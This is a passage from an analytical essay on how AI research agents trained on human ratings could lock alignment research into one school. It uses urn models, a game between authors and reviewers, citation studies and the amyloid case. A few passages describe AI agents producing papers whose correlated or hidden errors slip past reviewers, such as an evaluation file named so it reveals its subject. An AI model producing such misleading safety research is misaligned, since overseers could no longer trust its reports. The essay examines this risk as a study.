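With an exponent of 1.5 and a 60% share, A's odds are 1.5, so *c* has to exceed the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22. Evidence that strong would turn an even split into 55/45 in B's favor. After three rounds without a check, A's share is 79.7%, and *c* has to exceed 1.98, enough to turn an even split into 66/34. After five rounds, *c* has to exceed 4.66.

The same evidence can therefore correct the loop only if it arrives early enough. Suppose *c* is 1.5. If the check begins at once, A's share falls from 60% to 55.1% in the first round and 47.5% in the second, and B takes the lead. If the check begins two rounds later, A already has 71.3%, and its share keeps rising, to 72.4% and then 73.9%. The threshold is a share of 69.2%, where the loop's push toward A balances the evidence for B.

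At an exponent of exactly 1 there is no such line, and any steady evidence for B, however weak, eventually overcomes A's lead. Below 1, the field settles on a mixture that depends on the evidence, not on the starting shares. For example, with an exponent of 0.5 and a check of 1.22, B ends up with about 60% even if it began with 10%.

### Urn models of increasing returns

Probability theorists have studied this kind of process for decades with imaginary urns. An urn holds balls of two colors, and at each step someone adds a ball whose color depends on the current mix. Arthur, whose model of competing technologies appeared earlier, also used urns to explain how markets settle on one product. In the version closest to the loop, if a color has share *x*, the chance that the next ball has that color is

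*x*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + (1 − *x*)^*a*).

This is the one-round formula for two schools, written in shares instead of odds. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that when *a* is above 1, an even split is unstable and one color's share approaches 100%. Early chance events decide which color wins, and the winning color can represent the inferior product. Unlike a panel of raters, an urn keeps all its old balls, so each new one matters less than the one before. This makes the urn a better model of a growing collection of papers.

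Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, describe how the outcome depends on the exponent when the colors are equally attractive. Below 1, the shares become equal wherever they started. At 1, they settle at a random split. Above 1, one color wins every step after some point.

They also review a formula for how much an early lead helps. It is exact only for very large urns and approximate for smaller ones. At an exponent of 1.5, a school with 52 of the first 100 papers would have about a 71% chance of taking over the field, and a school with 60 would have about a 99.8% chance. A new field with few papers is therefore unpredictable, but the outcome is mostly settled by the time outsiders can see a clear leader.

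The results change when one color is more attractive in its own right. With an exponent below 1, the better color gets a larger share but does not take over. At 1, it takes over from any starting point. Above 1, the worse color can still win if its head start is large enough, so lock-in against the evidence requires an exponent above 1 in these models. If B's work is 1.5 times as attractive as A's at equal size and the exponent is 1.5, Gottfried and Grosskinsky's conditions put the dividing line for a large urn at a 69.2% share for A, the same as in the calculation above.

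Urn models also leave out the fact that people retire. *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour* (De Langhe and Greiff, 2010) simulated 1,000 scientists who each chose one of five schools in every period. Each scientist contributed to the school she scored highest. Her score for a school was her personal preference for it, between 0 and 1, plus a weight times the school's share of recent output. When the weight was 1 or more, everyone ended up in one school and stayed there, because no personal preference could outweigh that school's share of output.

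When the weight was below 1 and new scientists replaced old ones, no school stayed dominant. In one run with a weight of 0.75, a school attracted more than 40% of the scientists around period 100 and later lost its lead. Newcomers usually began in a large school, as students follow their teachers, but they had preferences of their own and could leave. If newcomers to alignment research acquired their preferences from a research agent's papers, turnover would bring in fewer dissenters.

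De Langhe and Greiff also let scientists become attached to the school they had worked in. At a weight of 1, this attachment raised the average time to lock-in from 66 periods to about 390 or more, but lock-in still happened. The model leaves out the quality of the work, so it can't show whether the smaller schools deserved the extra time.

### A game between authors and reviewers

Lock-in can arise without a reward model or raters with strong loyalties. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can happen when authors and reviewers each do what benefits them most, given what the others are doing.

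Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, which is riskier but may contribute more. Reviewers choose between careful review, checking the important claims, and proxy review, relying on easily judged signs of merit such as polish, a familiar structure or an automated score. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

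An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the effort the work takes, on a scale where an acceptance is worth 1. In Liu and colleagues' main example, acceptance-oriented work takes 0.1 in effort and exploratory work takes 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones. For proxy reviewers, the two rates are swapped.

| Author's strategy | Payoff under careful review | Payoff under proxy review |
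|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If *y* is the share of reviews that are proxy reviews, acceptance-oriented work has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4*y*, so it becomes the better choice once *y* exceeds 25%. Because it takes less effort, authors start to switch to it while nearly three-quarters of reviews are still careful.

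Proxy review saves reviewers time, especially when many acceptance-oriented papers add to their workload. Careful review gives them the satisfaction or reputation of being accurate. If *x* is the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work, proxy review has an advantage over careful review of −0.2 + 0.4*x*, which is positive when *x* exceeds 50%. More advantageous strategies gradually spread among both authors and reviewers.

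A community can be stable either when everyone explores and reviews carefully or when everyone takes shortcuts, provided two conditions hold. First, shortcuts in each group must make shortcuts more attractive to the other group. Second, for members of each group, taking a shortcut must be worse than not taking one when nobody in the other group does, and better when everybody does.

The community moves to the careful outcome if it is below both thresholds and to the shortcut outcome if it is above both. If it is above only one, the outcome depends on where it starts and how fast each group adapts. Liu and colleagues derive the exact boundary between the two outcomes. Their formula implies that if both groups adapt equally fast and 20% of authors do acceptance-oriented work, the careful outcome prevails as long as proxy reviews make up less than about 58% of all reviews. If 80% of authors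 do such work, the limit is about 5%.

Faster adaptation by reviewers helps from some starting points and hurts from others. Of the 1,681 starting points that Liu and colleagues tested, 462 led to the careful outcome when reviewers adapted at a quarter of the authors' speed, 532 at equal speed, and 642 at four times the speed.

Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both outcomes, so counting accepted papers would not distinguish them. If an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value of accepted work per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the shortcut outcome. If acceptance-oriented papers were instead worth 1.2, the shortcut outcome would be better, at 0.78. Nobody's behavior would change, because the forces that keep a community in one outcome do not depend on that outcome's value to science.

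Partial reform fails because no one gains by moving first. When everyone takes shortcuts, an author who switches to exploratory work loses 0.3, and a reviewer who switches to careful review loses 0.2. If the conference pays outside experts to review half of all papers carefully, acceptance-oriented work still has an advantage of 0.1, so authors keep doing it. The audits must cover more than 75% of papers to guarantee that the cycle ends. Alternatively, the conference can pay reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2 for careful review.

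A temporary bonus can be enough if it lasts until ordinary incentives favor the careful outcome. When shortcuts started at 80% in both groups, a bonus of 0.3 had to last 43 units of model time, which have no equivalent in months or years. If it ended sooner, the community went back toward shortcuts. Weak support can also protect a community that is still near the careful outcome, so early correction takes less support in this model, as it does in the repeated-round calculation.

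For a field with research agents, the most worrying change is that papers take less effort to produce. When Liu and colleagues let acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers for every exploratory one, aiming for acceptance became the more rewarding strategy even if all reviews were careful, and the careful outcome was no longer stable. In other variations, where authors' choices no longer made proxy review more attractive, both starting points the team tested led to the careful outcome.

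All the payoffs are invented, and the evidence for the assumptions behind them is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people favored proposals that human experts had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o did not. This fits the assumption that exploratory work does worse under automated review. However, the randomized experiment at ICML found almost no difference in acceptance rates between two policies on AI use, although it did not compare careful reviews with superficial ones.

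The game also has no schools of thought. The same logic would apply to alignment research if reviewers under time pressure relied on the leading school's template, for instance by looking for a table of benchmark results. A theorist who submitted a proof would then do worse, and so would a reviewer who took three days to check it.

### When early agreement is costly

Researchers can agree too early even when they are all honest and learn from evidence. In 1954, a study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living there, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Few researchers took the idea seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who then helped show that it was right, won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

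The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models of this kind of mistake in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes them with a medical example. Doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but they don't know that a new one works slightly more often. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

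Patients who take the old drug provide no information about the new one. So if the new drug is better but a run of bad luck leads everyone to switch to the old one, the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed faster but were more often wrong. In a sparser network, the unlucky results reached fewer people, so someone usually kept testing the new drug long enough to convince the others.

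A neglected school of research is in the same position as the abandoned drug. The outside check in the earlier calculation had constant strength, but evidence for B comes mostly from people who work on B. As their number falls, the check probably weakens just when it needs to be stronger. *Bandit Social Leaning Dynamics with Exploration Episodes*, a 2026 paper on people who learn from one another's choices, also reports that users who prefer what already looks best don't explore enough to find good alternatives.

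But Zollman's result holds only under narrow conditions. He set the drugs' success rates at 0.5 and 0.501. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with a wider gap between the drugs, larger groups and more patients per round. Sparse networks improved accuracy only when learning was very hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and almost equal options. Otherwise they just slowed everyone down. Wu and O'Connor likewise point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that ways of keeping a community diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

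This suggests that how quickly alignment researchers should agree depends on the question. Quick agreement is efficient when two training methods differ clearly on a trusted test. Most conceptual questions look more like Zollman's hard case, since the evidence is thin and few people work on each one. They may be even harder, because researchers may not share a standard for success, whereas the doctors in his model agree about what counts as a cure.

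Even if everyone can see which approach is more promising, a community may do better by splitting up. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use one of two methods. If *n* people work on method *i*, its chance of success is

*p*_*i*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p*_*i* is the most the method can achieve with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. For simplicity, at most one method can succeed. Kitcher showed that with *N* people in total, some should work on the weaker method whenever

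ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*.

With 100 chemists, *p*₁ = 0.6, *p*₂ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.02, the chance of success is 52% if all of them use the stronger method. It rises to 59% if 33 of them use the weaker method instead, because they would have added little to a crowded project. But if *k* were only 0.005, all 100 should use the stronger method.

Research agents increase *N*, so by this formula they strengthen the case for dividing the work. A field with thirty people may need most of them on one approach to make progress. With thousands of agents, the next thousand papers on the leading approach will probably add less than the first thousand on a neglected one.

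Choosing between theories adds the risk of accepting a false one. Suppose the evidence gives two rival theories probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If everyone develops the likelier one, Kitcher counts the result as +*u*₁ if it is true and −*u*₁ if it is false, for an expected value of 0.2*u*₁. If the community splits and gives both theories a fair trial, the expected value is *pu*₂, where *p* is the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems and *u*₂ is the value of settling the question correctly. With *u*₁ = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *u*₂ = 0.8, splitting is worth 0.4, twice as much as agreeing. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, agreeing would be worth 0.6 and would be better than splitting. People who expect dangerous AI soon have a reason to agree earlier, because they value immediate progress more.

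Kitcher thought that ambition could produce a good division of labor without planning. If the chemists who use the successful method have an equal chance of a prize, the less crowded method becomes more attractive. In the example above, this would send nine of the 100 chemists to the weaker method and raise the chance of success to 55%. Ambition may not produce this division when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because a chemist who switches alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's solution was for a laboratory director to move a whole group at once, which a developer could easily do with research agents.

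De Langhe and Greiff object that this competition works only among people who want the same prize. Within a school, the other members are rivals who might solve your problem first. But to someone choosing between schools, they are also people who will think that problem matters. A doctoral student may therefore find a school more rewarding because it is crowded.

### How strong the outside check is in alignment research

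Many sciences get things wrong for a while and recover. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of the luminiferous ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Experiment and a better theory eventually ruled it out. The paper credits such recoveries to iteration, in which researchers build on a wrong idea, something fails, and they revise the idea.

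It argues that alignment research can't rely on this. Researchers want to know whether a powerful deployed model will behave badly, and they can't safely find out by deploying it. Instead they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and use judgment to decide what the results mean. If that judgment is wrong, they may find out through a disaster. In the repeated-round model, the most reliable outside check would arrive many rounds late, when it would need to be strongest to correct the loop.

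Earlier checks may fail because the errors are correlated. Suppose an agent writes ten papers that each support the claim that its successor is safe, and each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they can all be wrong one time in five. According to Bowkis and colleagues, errors could be correlated because the agents share weights, training data and a reward model, because the human reviewers share biases, or because the papers rely on the same concepts and methods.

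Members of a school share assumptions, so a field with only one school has fewer independent chances to catch errors. If two raters from the same school approve a paper, that may be little more evidence that the paper is sound than one approval would be. A second school is therefore valuable even if it is less productive.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect automated research to hide its errors better than human research does. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to check for, such as giving an evaluation file a name that reveals the test's subject to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues argue this without experiments and do not measure how common such hidden errors are.

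The main reason for optimism is that some research can be graded by its outcomes, so a score can contradict the raters' judgment. Chen and colleagues' agents similarly switched methods on jailbreaks when the scores conflicted with the literature. If two schools predict different results for the same measurement, the evidence could easily be strong enough to overcome one school's modest lead.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that even tasks that look clear-cut involve many judgment calls, such as which behaviors to test, how to build the environment and how to read a transcript. They expect agents to propose their own metrics eventually, and a flaw in a metric would carry over to all the research that optimizes it. Access to the work behind a paper helps with some of this. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI research systems in which auditors detected hidden methodological problems with 53.7%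 accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when they also had records of how the agents did the work. Such records can reveal data leakage or selective reporting, but not whether the experiment was worth doing.

Some developers hope that training on enough checkable tasks will also improve judgment on tasks that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a version in which an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then designs a new one. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will still learn to predict their results, and the developer won't discover the problem without a trustworthy way to grade the new test.

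Outcome scores also give little help to a school with few metrics, such as agent foundations. A developer who gave more weight to measured results would strengthen the check among empirical methods but shift work away from theory. In the repeated-round model, *c* would then be below 1 for the theorists, so the check would add to the leader's advantage.

Proof checkers give theorists a partial substitute, because a machine can confirm a result like the earlier theorem about off switches. Raters still have to judge whether the theorem applies to the models that companies build.

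## How citation fashions and narrowing in human science compare

Human scientists also learn their field from work that earlier scientists approved of, and some of them later judge the next generation's work. This slower version of the loop has existed for as long as journals and grants have. Sociologists and economists have studied parts of it, mostly by counting papers and citations, with far more data than anyone has on research agents.

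### Cumulative advantage and merit

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price built a mathematical model of the same process, which he called cumulative advantage. In the model's simplest form, a paper's chance of being cited next is proportional to one plus the number of citations it already has.

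Suppose two equally good papers compete for 100 citations under Price's rule. Each has an even chance of getting the first one. The paper that gets it then has a two-thirds chance of getting the second, and so on. After 100 citations, every possible split, from 100–0 to 0–100, is equally likely. The chance that one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other is 51%. If a fair coin toss decided each citation, that chance would be less than one in a million. In urn-model terms, Price's rule has an exponent of 1, so early luck has lasting effects, but neither paper has to end up with nearly all the citations.

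Better papers also attract more citations, so the counts alone don't show how much of a lead is luck. How fast an idea spread may offer a clue. Yun, Kim and Jeong (2015), in *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution*, tracked scientific concepts in English texts from 1800 to 2008. Concepts whose early use passed a threshold, even slightly, could last much longer than those that fell short. Their model of this pattern implies that, among widely adopted ideas, those that caught on slowly tended to have more innate strength than those that caught on fast, presumably because popularity helped the slow ones less.

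A citation isn't always an endorsement, either. The review *The Matthew effect in empirical data* cites research showing that criticized papers are highly influential. The judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citation counts would count every critical citation in the paper's favor.

### How citations can hide contrary evidence

Selective citation can make a claim look much better supported than it is. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibers produce beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations about it among them.

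Four papers with supporting data received 94% of the citations to primary evidence, and six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim received the other 6%. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, which also produced two of the neglected papers, so the neglect doesn't seem to have been personal. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 of them. The other seven patients each had at most five affected fibers, in biopsy samples that typically contain thousands.

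Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Four reviews by a single research group appeared in 95% of the chains. An early paper had suggested that amyloid might build up before other damage appeared, and some later papers cited it as if it had shown this.

The claim also influenced funding. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 grant proposals and received nine, apparently the most relevant ones. Eight of the nine funded proposals contained biased citations or presented unsupported statements as fact.

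To measure the effect of selective citing, he simulated a literature in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the comparable contrary evidence available at the time. He ranked the papers with a method that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six neglected papers now counted as authorities, alongside the supporting ones.

Greenberg studied why people believed the claim and ran no experiments to test it. He also chose a single case, so his numbers don't show how common the problem is. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, authors who favored the operation cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations.

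Many authors in Greenberg's network may not have known about the contrary data, since no review article mentioned it. The loop in alignment research would work in much the same way. A newcomer who learned about shutdown from an agent's summaries might never hear of the theorem, and she could write an honest summary that also left it out.

### Why established work is hard to displace

In large fields, established papers can keep their standing even if nobody cites selectively. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each year's ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers with the next year's. The predicted correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000.

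"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" suggests two reasons why new ideas may struggle in large fields. Readers and reviewers with too much to read make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so unfamiliar ideas do badly. And when many new ideas arrive at once, readers divide their attention among them, so none gets enough to spread through the whole field. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

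Chu and Evans also measured disruption, meaning how often later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The share of papers that were more disruptive than not fell from 49% in subjects with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in subjects with 100,000. The number of such papers still rose, from about 490 a year to about 13,000. The largest fields therefore still produce plenty of unconventional work, but any one piece of it has a smaller chance of becoming widely known.

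Large subjects also tend to be older, and age could explain some of the pattern. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares each subject with itself over time and adjusts for the calendar year. In that analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between rankings by only 0.09. At that rate, growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise it by 0.18, a little over a third of the difference in the main comparison. The effect of size is probably real but smaller than in the main comparison.

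Experienced researchers also seem to cite the best-known papers more as their field grows. In electrical engineering, the field's current size had 16 to 30 times as much effect on how often authors cited the most famous papers as its size when they entered. If research agents multiplied the number of alignment papers by a hundred, people who had learned the field when it was smaller would probably also fall back on the best-known work. This could happen without a reward model or any bias toward one school of thought.

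A single dominant scientist can also discourage new approaches. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

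After a star's death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the increase offset the decline. The increase was greatest for papers in the top 1% by citations, at about 38%. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its mainstream topics, but they drew on different and more recent research and often didn't cite the star.

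The stars had not blocked these outsiders through formal power. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on federal grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star. The increase after a star's death was mostly confined to the subfields of the most eminent stars. It also seemed smaller where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group or the star's collaborators controlled funding, though those differences were less certain.

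A field could therefore lose good work without anyone rejecting it, because people who might have done it went elsewhere. That is worrying for alignment research, where the leading school could have thousands of agents answering any challenge within days. But the newcomers in this study did not publish more papers in total. They moved into the star's subfield from other work, so the study doesn't show that science as a whole gained.

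### AI tools and the range of topics

AI tools may already be narrowing science, even without being trained on researchers' tastes. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, for those that used AI. They trained a language model to recognize such papers from their titles and abstracts and found 310,957.

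Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI were expected to lead a project 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding and measured how spread out samples of papers were. Samples of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

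The 4.63% figure is the difference between AI papers and non-AI papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole became that much narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they would tend to be close together because they share methods and vocabulary. The papers that grew out of an AI paper covered a slightly wider range than those that grew out of a non-AI paper.

Hao and colleagues favor data availability as the explanation for the narrowing. AI is most useful on questions with plenty of data, so scientists who use it concentrate on those questions. Funding and a topic's earlier popularity were almost unrelated to where scientists adopted AI. The same effect probably exists in alignment research, where current models generate plenty of data about compliance and almost none about idealized agents.

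Most of the evidence predates large language models, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences. More recent evidence is more favorable to AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that use AI score higher on two measures of novelty and two of citation impact. The benefits depended on how researchers used AI, and work that adapted it creatively to a scientific field did well on both novelty and impact. But individual papers can become more novel while the collection becomes less varied, as happened with the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

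Research teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 for other teams. If agents also reduce the need for junior staff in alignment research, fewer people will learn the field by doing it, and more of its future raters may know it mainly from what agents have written.

### Whether dominant paradigms use up their successors' ideas

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that each breakthrough in AI research draws so many researchers to one approach that it depletes the variety of ideas from which the next breakthrough could come. If they are right, a school's success could harm its field even when that success is deserved.

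One study analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally each year's papers were spread across these keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and close to 1 for extreme concentration. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period, while the shares of systems research and theory fell.

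This is good evidence that attention became more concentrated. The upturn also appeared when the team used five or fifteen keywords per abstract. Their figures on career changes show a steady drift toward AI, with a lot of movement in both directions, and are less dramatic than they first appear. Of 918,862 moves between AI, systems and theory, 53.8% ended in AI. At most 46.2% left AI, so its net gain was at least 7.6% of the total, or about 70,000 moves.

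The evidence for exhaustion is weaker. Lu and colleagues treated each noun as an idea. An idea counted as in use if it appeared in at least ten papers in one year and at least ten in the next, and as abandoned after three years out of use. The number of ideas in use grew after each breakthrough, leveled off, and then fell below the predicted ceiling. The fall was modest after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet made deep learning popular, and severe after the transformer.

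Nouns are a rough substitute for ideas. A new argument that uses only familiar words would not count, but the name of a popular dataset would. Results were similar with phrases, but a new phrase isn't necessarily a new idea either.

The curve they fitted is also flexible enough to match almost any rise followed by a dip, because it has six adjustable numbers and the period between AlexNet and the transformer supplies only about six yearly counts. An idea has to reappear the next year to count, so ending the data in December 2025 makes the most recent years look worse and could exaggerate the latest decline. Lu and colleagues consider the period since 2022 too short for a definite conclusion.

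Even a real decline could have other explanations. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* found that 91% of the fields in its sample followed one common curve of growth and decline. Fields may shrink because researchers have answered the most accessible questions, whether or not anyone neglected the alternatives.

Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology, but in one case a breakthrough restored variety, which complicates their argument. After the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the number of ideas in use grew much more than the number of new ones. Lu and colleagues say this is probably because AlphaFold solved structures that earlier methods could not, which revived research that had nearly stopped.

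The data don't test the main claim, which is about successors. A test would have to check whether fields with more variety left reached their next breakthrough sooner, or whether a particular breakthrough failed to arrive because its ingredients had disappeared. As Lu and colleagues point out, neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they took over AI. That history is a reason to keep unpopular approaches alive, but it also shows that such approaches can survive for a long time with little support.

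The study's simulation is closer to the loop. It has 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers per round while the rest submit about two. Under reciprocal review, a policy that several AI conferences use, people who submit more papers must review more. The strongest version tested raises the five prolific scientists' share of the weight in choosing reviewers from 5% to about a third, before the model matches reviewers to topics. Accepted papers then cluster around those five scientists' tastes. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers care far more about taste than quality, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

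This study and the two above on large fields and AI tools use different measures, but they share an author, James Evans, and a general view of how science stagnates. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated teams would be.

### Two readings of the amyloid hypothesis

Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how hard it can be to tell whether a dominant view deserves its position. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that a buildup of beta-amyloid in the brain starts the disease and leads to the other damage. The hypothesis soon guided most of the search for treatments. Greenberg's study concerned the same protein, but in muscle, so it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is right about the brain.

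On one reading, the amyloid theory captured Alzheimer's research. Companies tested amyloid drugs for about two decades with almost no success, and one drug, semagacestat, made patients worse. Supporters attributed the failures to treating patients too late or targeting the wrong form of the protein. Such explanations can be correct, but they make a theory hard to refute. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in STAT that scientists with other theories had struggled to get grants and publish their work. A prominent 2006 paper on one form of amyloid contained manipulated images and was not retracted until 2024. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the amyloid drug aducanumab even though its outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit inadequate. The manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

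On the other reading, the field was following its best evidence. Rare mutations that increase production of the most harmful forms of amyloid cause Alzheimer's at an early age. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene the body uses to make amyloid, and they develop the disease unusually often and early. In 2012 researchers in Iceland described a mutation in the same gene that lowers amyloid production and protects against the disease. Rival theories had no comparable evidence about what starts the disease, and several drugs that target tau, another protein involved in it, also failed. In 2022 a trial with about 1,800 patients found that lecanemab, a drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months.

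That benefit was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Critics doubt that patients would notice the difference. Supporters see the result as the first clear sign that treating the supposed cause changes the course of the disease.

The two readings are partly compatible. The genetic evidence makes it very likely that amyloid plays a part in at least some cases, which justified a large research program. But that evidence doesn't show that the program should have been as large as it was. To settle that, we would need to know what research on inflammation or infection would have found with more money and people, which nobody can observe. The 2006 paper doesn't settle it either, because the genetic evidence never depended on that paper.

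Alzheimer's research also had a much better outside check than most alignment research. A randomized trial can contradict every expert in the field, and many trials did. Even so, the first widely accepted positive result came 30 years after the hypothesis, and researchers did not respond to the failures in between by spreading their efforts evenly across theories. A trial can show that a particular drug doesn't work, but it can't show how researchers should divide their time among theories.

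### How the AI loop would differ

The table compares ordinary scientific fashion with the loop. The right-hand column is mostly inference.

| | Fashion in human science | The AI loop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one cycle | Years to decades | Years if each round waits for newly trained people, perhaps months if models do the rating |
| Independence of judges | Many judges, though they often read the same reviews | One reward model may score everything an agent writes |
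| Generational turnover | Leaders retire or die, and outsiders may then enter | Developers replace models often, but the new ones learn from much of the same material |
| Cost of dissent | Lost grants, jobs and publications | Mostly computing time, if someone assigns the work |
| Outside checks | Strong for drugs and physical predictions, but often slow | Strong for benchmarks and proofs, weak for conceptual claims |

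Speed may be the most important difference. In the repeated-round calculation with an exponent of 1.5, a school's share rose from 60% to more than 95% in five rounds. If each round required a new class of doctoral students, five rounds would take decades, and outside evidence would have many chances to arrive. With models as raters and two model releases a year, they would take two and a half years. A research program as long as the one on amyloid could then go through dozens of rounds before its first decisive result.

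Training also acts on an agent more directly than fashion acts on a person. A scientist whose papers attract few citations can still believe in her approach and, if she has tenure, keep working on it. An agent that gets low scores for an approach becomes less likely to propose it. Human fields retain some stubborn researchers without anyone planning it, but a developer would have to deliberately keep models that favor unfashionable approaches.

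Turnover among models could help or hurt. In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, outsiders brought in ideas from other literatures after a star scientist died. A new model brings in few outside ideas if its developer trains it on its predecessor's papers and ratings. But turnover can happen faster than in human science, because a developer who suspects that a reward model has become too narrow can replace it the same week if less biased ratings are available.

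The problem could be smaller with AI than it is among people, partly because agents have no careers to protect. An outsider who hesitates to spend five years challenging a famous scientist might ask 50 agents to spend a weekend on it, and she would lose little if the attempt failed. Young researchers could take up an unpopular question without their first job depending on the answer.

Agents can also read far more than people can. The overload that Chu and Evans describe comes partly from the limits of human attention. Greenberg had to search 766 papers to find six that his colleagues had overlooked. An agent could run a similar search for every important claim in alignment research and list the contrary evidence next to each one. This would work only if its developer rewarded it for finding that evidence. An agent that learned what matters from citation counts would probably overlook contrary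 evidence that is rarely cited, as Greenberg's colleagues did.

The most useful difference may be that a developer can repeat the process under other conditions, whereas nobody can rerun Alzheimer's research from 1992 with another theory in the lead. A developer can train two copies of one agent on ratings from two different schools, give them the same open problems, and see which results hold up when the other school checks them.

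## Early warning signs and how to measure them

In the repeated-round calculation, evidence strong enough to reverse the loop at the start was too weak to do so two rounds later. To act in time, a developer would need measurements that change in the first round or two, and a way to tell whether the loop or good evidence caused a change.

### The effective number of schools

An obvious sign of narrowing is a fall in the number of schools, but a simple count treats a school with one paper like a school with a thousand. The effective number of schools is the number of equally large schools that would give the same diversity as the observed shares. If *p*_*i* is the share of school *i*, then

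*H* = −Σ *p*_*i* ln *p*_*i*, and the effective number is e^*H*.

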